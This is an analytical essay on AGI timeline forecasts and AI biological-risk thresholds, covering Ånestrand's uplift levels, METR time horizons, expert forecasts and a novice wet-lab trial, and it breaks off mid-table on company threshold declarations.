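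Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective computing power grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, it would cover that distance in about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take under 12. Another analyst found a similar shift after putting the newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model, where the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The episode supports some of what Yudkowsky said, including that Cotra's dates were too late. One poorly researched input shifted the date by more than a decade, and her wide distribution still gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. However, Yudkowsky expected new methods to make her calculation irrelevant, and as Alexander notes, no shift that large has happened. Because the model's assumptions were explicit, other people could find the faulty one and replace it,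 which they could not have done with a refusal to forecast. This verdict is provisional because Alexander is judging the 2020 forecast against today's expectations, not AGI's actual arrival.

Yudkowsky has sometimes given dates. As a teenager in 1999, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. In 2021 he suggested, with three question marks, that if AI trained with then-current methods ended the world, it would probably do so before 2040. Alexander mentions a half-serious bet in which Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky advises people who can't find a sharper model to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty, but he objects to centring it on a figure from a bad model.

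### How wide one person's forecast can be

Even forecasters known for early dates can have very wide distributions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence reportedly ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th. Lifland's reportedly ran from 2028 to 2165.

The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reproduced, for AI that matches top experts, had a median of 2030. By Ord's breakdown, 37% of the probability lay after January 2033, so someone who hears "2030" and allows only three years either way will underestimate the chance of a later arrival. If such AI had not arrived by February 2033, that alone would not show the forecast was wrong.

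The 168-year span can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence an 88% chance of arriving by 2100 and spreads another 2% over the following 95 years. Their 90% date is 2195. If they raise the chance by 2100 to 90%, that date moves to 2100, although their view has barely changed. The chance of arrival by fixed years, such as 2028, 2035 and 2050, is a steadier way to describe a forecast with a long tail.

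### What decisions require

Plans need probabilities because precautions cost money. If a precaution would fully prevent some damage, it is worth paying for when

chance that the damage would otherwise occur > cost of the precaution ÷ damage it would prevent

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives before 2030. It is worth building if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 5%. A retraining programme that costs the same but would save only $1.5 billion is worth funding if that chance is above 67%. A median forecast gives the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, so it is the right figure only for someone whose precaution costs half of what it would save.

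Sarma and colleagues describe the common view that being unprepared for AGI would be worse than preparing too early, but warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. A probability estimate limits how much precaution the stakes can justify. If the chance of AGI before 2030 were 0.1%, for example, the $1 billion safeguard would not be worth building.

Numerical forecasts can also be scored, while a word like "plausibly" can't. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2030 gets a penalty of 0.09 if it arrives by then and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single score reveals little about a forecaster, but scores on many smaller milestones would provide some of the track record that Sarma and colleagues find missing.

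### Putting the 10% date first

Some campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence want the 10% date to replace the median as the headline figure. They argue that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of an alien fleet landing this year, nobody would plan around the year in which the chance reached 50%. By the formula above, the 10% date is the right one for any precaution that would prevent losses of ten times its cost, as long as planners start early enough to have the precaution in place by then.

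Early percentiles have also differed less than medians.

| Forecast | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 |
| Survey of AI authors, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | 2031 | 2052 |
| Survey of AI authors, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo's forecast, as reproduced by Ord | 2027 | 2030 |

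The medians span 31 years, but the 10% dates span only nine, even though the forecasts define the event differently. A government that had planned around the 10% dates would always have been preparing for the 2020s. Some of this agreement is artificial, because nobody can forecast a year in the past and the first three 10% dates all fell nine to eleven years after the forecast. Respondents may take a small chance to mean "within about a decade."

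The 10% date is also more sensitive to a loose definition of AGI. In 2026 the campaigners put the 10% date in that same year, using a combined forecast based partly on Metaculus. Critics replied that an AI could pass the easier Metaculus checklist without being capable of anything dangerous. People who disagree about the basic picture can also give very different estimates of small probabilities. One opponent put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far below 1 in 10,000.

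The date by which forecasters give AGI a 10% chance of arriving will usually pass without it, as the 2022 date from Müller and Bostrom's survey did. If campaigners correctly announce a 10% chance of AGI in each of five successive years, there is a 59% chance that it will not arrive in any of them. By then much of their audience may have stopped listening, even though every forecast was correct.

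## A 2025 forecast that places a biological threshold just before AGI

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, forecast AGI for 2028 in *AI and Biological Risk* (2025), without giving a month. He also dated four levels of biological ability and put the highest in early 2028. The EA Forum's *AI forecasting* page lists the post under 2 October 2025, so his forecasts can now be compared with more than a year of evidence.

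### The four levels

Ånestrand's levels depend on who is using the AI and whether the work involves new research. Basic support is help that requires no advanced research, such as help with acquiring a known weapon. Advanced support is help with the research needed to develop a new one. His median dates were:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Basic support | already passed, some months before the post | late 2025 |
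| Advanced support | late 2026 | early 2028 |

Basic support for novices corresponds to OpenAI and Anthropic's novice-uplift threshold, and advanced support for experts corresponds to their expert-uplift threshold. Ånestrand added the other two levels. He thinks a capable terrorist group might recruit a few specialists but would struggle to assemble a whole team, so AI that supplied the missing expertise would already matter. Advanced support for novices would let far more people produce something new.

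New research is harder than known work, and novices need more guidance than experts, so basic support for experts should come first and advanced support for novices last. The order of the other two is less obvious, but Ånestrand put basic support for novices a year before advanced support for experts because he thought new research was much harder to assist. Even the order of experts and novices depends on how one measures help. If help means improvement over working without AI, an expert may gain less than a novice because the expert needs less.

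Ånestrand based the first two dates mainly on test results and company statements. He thought AI had passed the first level because it beat most experts in a test of virology troubleshooting, researchers used it widely, and OpenAI had found that one of its models could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. For the second level, he noted that OpenAI described its models in April 2025 as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that Anthropic could no longer rule out such help from Claude Opus 4. He concluded that this level was at most a few months away and might already have been reached. Failing to rule out an ability doesn't show that it exists, so the date depends partly on whether reaching the level requires a demonstrated ability or only one that can't be ruled out.

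### Eight hours of software work as a stand-in

Expert uplift was harder to date because most published tests concerned novices. Anthropic relied on a single specialist to assess whether Claude Opus 4 could help experts. Ånestrand therefore used METR's time horizon for software tasks instead.

He started with GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and assumed a doubling time of four months. Reaching eight hours would take roughly two doublings, which gave a date of April 2026. He also observed that 80% horizons had historically been about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so an AI with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of 32 hours. Reaching that would take another two doublings, until December 2026.

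In the last step, Ånestrand judged that an AI able to complete complex eight-hour tasks fairly reliably could give experts advanced support, since it could do much of their work faster and more cheaply even if it was less intelligent than they were. He didn't derive the eight-hour figure from biology. If experts needed an AI that was reliable on 40-hour tasks, the same trend would reach that level in autumn 2027 instead.

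The forecast date also depends on the doubling time. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in May 2027, five months later than Ånestrand forecast.

### How the software forecast turned out

The 50% horizon probably passed eight hours slightly before Ånestrand's date of April 2026, since METR's rather uncertain 12-hour result came that February. When he wrote, forecasters on a prediction platform had given a 69% chance that the horizon would reach at least eight hours by August 2026.

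For the 80% horizon, the available figures point to dates on both sides of December.

| Starting figure | Assumption | 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, May 2026 | doubling every 3.6 months | early October 2026 |
| 27 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 80% horizon is a quarter as long | mid-December 2026 |
| 27 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 80% horizon is an eighth as long | April 2027 |

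The last row is included because the one-quarter rule was inaccurate in early 2026. By April, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, so the model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours had a ratio of at least eight to one. A ratio that large in November would mean that the 80% horizon had hardly grown since May, which seems unlikely. All three dates also assume that the newer, harder tasks are comparable with the old ones. Still, Ånestrand's forecast of the software trend was good.

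It is less clear how much an 80% horizon means. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa calls the 20% and 80% horizons "kind of fake" because METR's curve, which is defined only by its position and slope, can't fit them separately. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve makes the 20% horizon four times the 50% horizon, regardless of how the AI performs on very long tasks. Kwa, who helped introduce the measure, would prefer a more flexible curve.

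### From software to biology

Ånestrand called horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological ability, and there are several reasons to agree. METR's tasks mostly have clear answers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between AI's performance on such clean tasks and on messy ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure that gap include simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager, which have little in common with a biology laboratory.

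Research also has to produce new knowledge, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that a language model can't run experiments to create new empirical knowledge, though it can make existing knowledge much easier to find. This limits how much an AI could speed up an expert. If 40% of a project were reading, planning and analysis, and the rest were laboratory work, an AI that did the first part instantly would make the project about 1.7 times as fast. If "substantial" help meant doubling the pace, that AI wouldn't provide it even with an unlimited time horizon.

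Ånestrand also raised this problem of definition. He asked whether significant support would mean doubling the speed of development, halving its cost or something else, but did not settle on an answer.

Differences between fields can shift the date substantially. If the gap for helping experts with biological research were as large as the 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer tasks, and horizons in biology also doubled every four months, the eight-hour mark would come 21 to 27 months later, between September 2028 and March 2029. Expert uplift would then probably come after Ånestrand's date for AGI. Nobody has measured the gap for biology, and it may be much smaller, since a lot of expert support is reading and reasoning.

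The software trend therefore can't show whether AI reached the biological threshold by late 2026. Ånestrand named two better signs: companies reporting that their models had reached it, and credible reports of new biological discoveries made with AI's help.

### A biological date taken from the date of AGI

Ånestrand based his forecast for advanced support for novices on his median for AGI, 2028, rather than on biological tests or a software trend. He reasoned that AI would probably reach this biological threshold shortly before AGI, so he forecast early 2028.

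Ånestrand explained the connection with a thought experiment in which an expert virologist has to guide a few people with undergraduate biology degrees through original research using only phone calls, emails and video meetings. Even a very good scientist would find this difficult, because many steps are easier to demonstrate than to describe. An AI would have to plan the research, notice from a beginner's account that something had gone wrong, and explain what to do next. He thought an AI with that combination of abilities might be close to general intelligence.

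This is a plausible argument about how difficult the task is, but it provides no separate evidence about when AI will manage it. A reader who expects AGI in 2040 could accept every step and conclude that the biological threshold will arrive in 2039 or early 2040. The two dates in 2028 also can't corroborate each other, because the biological date is just the AGI date minus a few months. The subtraction makes the biological date look more precise than the AGI date, since Ånestrand placed the threshold in a particular part of 2028 but was too unsure about AGI to choose a month.

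He did not build a new forecast for AGI either. He referred readers to an essay arguing for AGI by 2030 and to *AI 2027*, which he read as placing AGI around May 2027. That date was earlier than Kokotajlo's own median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median as 2028 from February 2025.

In a comment on the post, Ånestrand compared his levels with the fictional AIs in that scenario. He thought Agent-2 would be more than able to help experts with new research but unable to guide novices through it, and that Agent-3, which arrives in March 2027, probably could. On his reading, the scenario leaves about two months between the last biological level and AGI.

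Ånestrand intended the post as groundwork for forecasting the yearly risk of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe. His posts listed on LessWrong don't include that forecast or revised dates. But his method makes the last date, for advanced support for novices, easy to update. Someone who now expects AGI in late 2027 would move that date into 2027 too.

### What containment proves

There is a stricter argument for the order. If the definition of AGI includes some ability, AGI can't exist until AI has that ability. The ability must therefore arrive before AGI or at the same moment, in every possible future. It follows that for any year:

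chance that the ability has arrived ≥ chance that AGI has arrived

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 must give every ability that AGI includes at least a 50% chance by then, so the median for any such ability can't be later than the median for AGI. The same rule can be used to compare separate forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. If such an AI could guide novices through new research, the chance of that ability before 2028 must be at least as high. Ånestrand's median of early 2028 implies a chance of a little under 50%, which is compatible with the lower part of the range but not with 65%.

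Because AGI would include the ability to guide novices, that ability must arrive no later than AGI. It could arrive ten years earlier, or on the same day if it is the last ability missing. Ånestrand's conclusion that it will arrive shortly before AGI also depends on his claim that guiding novices is nearly as hard as everything else AGI must do.

### Two medians do not give the median gap

Even when containment holds, subtracting one median from the other may give a misleading wait. Suppose there are three equally likely futures.

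| | Biological ability | AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years |
| Future B | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| Future C | 2031 | 2031 | none |
| Median | 2030 | 2031 | 4 years |

The median dates for the biological threshold and AGI are one year apart, but the median gap between the two events is four years. In two of the three futures, a government would have at least four years between them, rather than the roughly one year it would expect from the median dates alone.

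The error can also go the other way. If the pairs of dates were 2027 and 2034, 2028 and 2029, and 2033 and 2034, the medians would be 2028 and 2034, six years apart. The gaps would be seven years, one year and one year, so the median gap would be one year. (Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average gap is three years, and so is the difference between the average dates.)

Ånestrand avoided the mistake for his last level because he reasoned about the gap first and then subtracted it from the median for AGI. This works if the gap is short in every future. If the gap never exceeds six months, the median for the ability must lie within the six months before the median for AGI. If the gap could sometimes be several years, his subtraction might be wrong.

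The longer interval, from advanced support for experts in late 2026 to AGI in 2028, is harder to interpret because he based the first date on a software trend and the second on a general view of AGI. He did not forecast the interval itself.

### Where containment fails

Containment applies only if the definition of AGI includes the ability. Advanced support for experts more clearly meets this condition, because an AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work should make a useful research colleague. It is less certain that guiding novices remotely through new research does. Ånestrand's example would be hard for human experts, so an AI could match most of them and still fail at it. Definitions that require only "most" tasks, or exempt one task in ten, allow the same exception. The order is therefore least certain for the level he placed just before AGI.

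Whether a threshold is met may also depend on people's manual skill. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes a trial in which participants attempted a set of virology laboratory tasks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The language model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either. Models have improved and may now help more, but forecasting what an AI knows is clearly different from forecasting whether a beginner will succeed. If a threshold required half of all novices to succeed and only a tenth had the manual skill, even perfect advice would not be enough to meet it.

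Equipment and materials cause a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials. It recommends using its threshold for helping non-experts mainly to decide when to assess risks further or add safeguards. An AI can meet OpenAI's highest biological threshold by completing the whole process with connected laboratory tools and no human intervention. An AGI that could do any office job might not be able to do that for years. However, an AI can also meet the threshold by helping an expert develop a new threat, so OpenAI would have to declare the threshold met at whichever came first.

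GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* ties its thresholds more closely to AI. It identifies three technical barriers that currently make epidemics caused by lone attackers very unlikely, and proposes AI capabilities that would signal that those barriers are weakening. If AGI includes those capabilities, containment applies to them, even if it doesn't apply to a successful attack.

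Safeguards can also keep a dangerous ability from leading to harm. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts lowered their risk estimates almost to the starting level when they assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. A company could build an AGI that had the dangerous ability but reliably refused to use it for an attacker. In that case, a threshold based on what the unrestricted model can do would already have been reached, but one based on what the public can get from it might never be.

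Attackers may also have to wait for access. Ånestrand noted that openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by a few months, and he doubted that any company would release the weights of an AI as capable as Agent-3. He expected AGI to arrive soon after advanced support for novices, so with a delay of a few months, a company could have AGI internally before any outside group could use the biological ability.

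## Forecasts of AI's biological abilities compared with test results

One reason Ånestrand thought AI had already passed his first biological level was its score on a test of virology troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies of how well specialists predict such results. In the first, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on that test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the second, participants expected AI to more than double the share of beginners who completed the whole set of virology tasks in the laboratory trial, but the language model gave the beginners no clear advantage.

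### A test passed more than five years early

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Virologists who could search the internet averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median forecast was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts' dates for the other abilities in the survey fell between 2030 and 2040. Of the 46 experts, 78% had doctorates and 27 had worked on both biosecurity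 and laboratory biology.

After collecting the forecasts, the researchers measured how well teams of virologists do on the test and found that o3 already matched a top team. AI could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats, a second ability on the list.

Part of this error concerned the existing gap between AI and the virologists' teams, not the pace of progress. Nobody had yet measured the teams' performance when the respondents made their forecasts, so the respondents could not look up how far AI still had to go. Knowing this might not have helped much, because LEAP's panelists could look up the current time horizon and still gave dates for longer horizons that implied a sharp slowdown.

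### What experts thought the result would mean

The same experts estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI would match the top virology team in a test held in early 2026. That 1.2-percentage-point increase, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, comes to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

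The two figures also limit how likely the experts can have thought that assumption was. For one forecaster who gave both:

chance of the test result × 1.5% ≤ 0.3%

That chance can therefore be at most 20%. If it were higher, the futures in which AI passed would by themselves contribute more than the whole 0.3%. (The figures are medians for a group, so this is only a rough guide to what any individual believed.)

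By this reasoning, an expert who learned in 2025 that AI had matched the team should have raised their estimate most of the way from 0.3% to 1.5%. After the o3 result was public, the institute's second study surveyed a different mix of forecasters about 2028. It also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimates. The median was still 0.3%, and three quarters of the forecasters gave 1% or less.

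The 1.5% perhaps reflected the danger from more advanced AI in general, rather than from a high test score. Someone who expects an ability in the 2030s and has to imagine it in early 2026 will probably imagine that AI is ahead of schedule in every other way too. Another answer from the first study supports this reading. When experts assumed that AI would enable half of all non-experts to make a live virus, their median was 1.25%, slightly below the figure for the written test, although this scenario should be much more alarming than an AI answering questions about the work. The experts therefore seem to have treated both scenarios as loose signs of advanced AI, without working out what each would add to the risk.

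### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with safety classifiers switched off.

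Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours, with goals but no instructions. The tasks used low-risk materials to represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many participants completed all three "core" tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

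Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
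| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Of the tasks tested, growing cells came closest to showing a statistically significant difference (P = 0.059), and participants with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. However, the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result could be due to chance.

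The trial also recorded partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who reach a late step have usually completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a model that combined all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped a little or not at all, but it probably did not triple the chance of success.

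The main result is less certain because only nine people completed all three core tasks, four in one group and five in the other. About two in each group would have done so if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, a task open only to people who had already grown cells. The same few able people therefore seem to have succeeded at several tasks, and two more of them in the group with four would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

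### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
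|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. At a success rate of 27%, 21 people with AI would have completed the core tasks, but four did. The trial's designers were even more optimistic when they chose the number of participants, assuming that 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without.

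Virologists made the worst forecasts of the actual rates, mainly because they misjudged beginners. They expected AI to raise success by a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. Perhaps virologists have mostly watched beginners who had a supervisor nearby, or have forgotten how long they took to learn the basics. The comparison is noisy because it included only 17 virologists, but superforecasters stayed lowest and virologists highest in more than three quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamples of the data.

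The trial contradicts the success rates the forecasters predicted more clearly than it contradicts the relative benefit they expected from AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A larger trial could still find that AI doubles a beginner's very low chance of success.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%, only about double the original 0.3%.

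The forecasters' median predictions for a repeat of the study were 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030, a difference of about three people in a group of 77. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a range barely wider than the 1.3 points that one extra success would add. After their earlier forecasts proved much too high, the forecasters moved almost all the way to the latest measurement and predicted little change from it by 2030. If AI's practical help improves as quickly as its test scores have, they will have repeated the first study's mistake.

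### Why practical help lags behind test scores

Manual skill is the obvious explanation. An AI can describe how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample uncontaminated, but a person still has to recognise the cells and keep the sample clean. Biologists call skill gained by doing the work tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

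But the results don't fit this explanation very well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Participants with AI did slightly worse than the others at assembling DNA, even though a crucial part of that task takes place on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that only 29 people in the AI group began their last attempt at the DNA task with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 and 41% of the 29. The lower rate had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so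 41% is an upper estimate of the success rate the others would have had with a correct plan. The models of mid-2025 had often given wrong advice, and beginners had no way to tell.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that people rely too heavily on inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest forms require only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, though, only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the equipment and materials provided. Even basic skills can take more than eight weeks to learn, but a determined person could spend longer learning them.

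The format of a written test also matters. An expert writes each VCT question and chooses which details to include, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the AI. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert user can also reject a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants worked only on computers, so the results did not depend on manual skill. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The reported figure of "4.16×" compares odds; accuracy rose about three and a half times. However, the AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so beginners missed some of the models' ability even without lab work. On one set of long-form virology questions, beginners with AI scored about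 the same as those without it.

Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, which may not have been enough. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture, which could have helped the AI work out what had gone wrong. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not measurably more successful at growing cells. Participants with AI also lost confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

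The age of the models cannot explain the original gap, because o3 matched the virologists and was also available in the trial. Age does matter when comparing the trial with a current test score, because laboratory evidence will nearly always cover older AI than test scores do. The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who worked on both the 2025 forecasting study and the trial, notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By contrast, SecureBio, a group that tests AI for biological risks, had preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after receiving early access to it on 26 October 2026.

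### Newer tests and trials

Test scores have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61% on the VCT, nearly three times the experts' average. It scored about the same on a revised test that is harder to pass by spotting shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of the result. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, and they come from a version of the model that did not have all the public safeguards. SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability. The model scored only three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, and it scored lower on a molecular biology test.

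Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants in 2025, and answer badly written questions better. This is the best reason to expect a repeat of the trial to find more benefit. But correct advice would remove only one obstacle. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task had followed a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of those without AI. Even then, few people would have completed all three core tasks, because only 18% succeeded at the virus task.

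AI still has weaknesses in tests that resemble everyday laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed but had difficulty applying it. A specialist might supply such a hint without thinking, but a beginner usually could not.

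Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar pattern among professional scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

New trials with people have mostly measured planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in a UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also says that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help. That finding alone does not show how much the AI contributed, since five of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks with only the internet.

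*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials and shows the same divide. In one of Anthropic's trials, which judged written plans, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by about 2.5. Active Site's participants could use the same model but had no clear advantage in the laboratory. Laboratory studies before Active Site's were tiny. One with eight people found no evidence of a benefit, and one with ten leaned towards AI but was too small to be conclusive.

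The AI company Reflection ran a small trial for its Beam model in 2026, again using written plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds no statistically significant difference between novices using Beam and novices using another AI model, Kimi K3. The comparison was useful for deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. It cannot show how much either model helps, because no group worked without AI. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

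People with some training may gain more than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that university-level training in biology helps users ask precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, though none of their plans was fully workable. Active Site's result is therefore little evidence of how much AI helps experts. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because teams of experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

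The 2026 evidence doesn't overturn the mid-2025 result as a measurement of what beginners could do with the AI of the time, but it does make that result a poor estimate of what they could do with current models. Righetti suggests repeating such trials about every six months and using the results to check what written tests mean. Until someone does, the date of novice uplift depends heavily on the kind of evidence a forecaster accepts. Judged by written plans, AI was giving substantial help by the end of 2025, close to Ånestrand's date for basic support to novices. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but it ended a few months before that date, so it can neither confirm nor refute his forecast.

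## The order in which AI companies have declared thresholds reached

An AI company has to decide which safeguards a model needs before releasing it, and can't wait a year for a laboratory trial each time. It usually explains the decision in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. These decisions give a dated record of when companies thought dangerous abilities had arrived. The first threshold that OpenAI and Anthropic each declared reached was help for novices with known biological weapons, in 2025. By late November 2026, neither had declared the threshold for helping experts with new weapons reached, but OpenAI had declared its top level for cyber ability and the lower of its two levels for AI that speeds up AI research.

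### What the levels mean

OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. Under it, a model is High in a domain if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them inside the company.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person |
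| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Automate AI research fully |

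The biology definitions come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI set out the Critical conditions for cybersecurity shortly before that model's release. The other three follow the April 2025 version of the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two biological and chemical thresholds. A model meets CB-1, the novice-uplift threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2, the expert-uplift threshold, if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. A separate threshold covers automated research, including AI research.

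Anthropic's policy has no equivalent for cyber ability, so its record can't show whether cyber or biology came first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber out of the core threat models, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

### The dated record

| Date | Model | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
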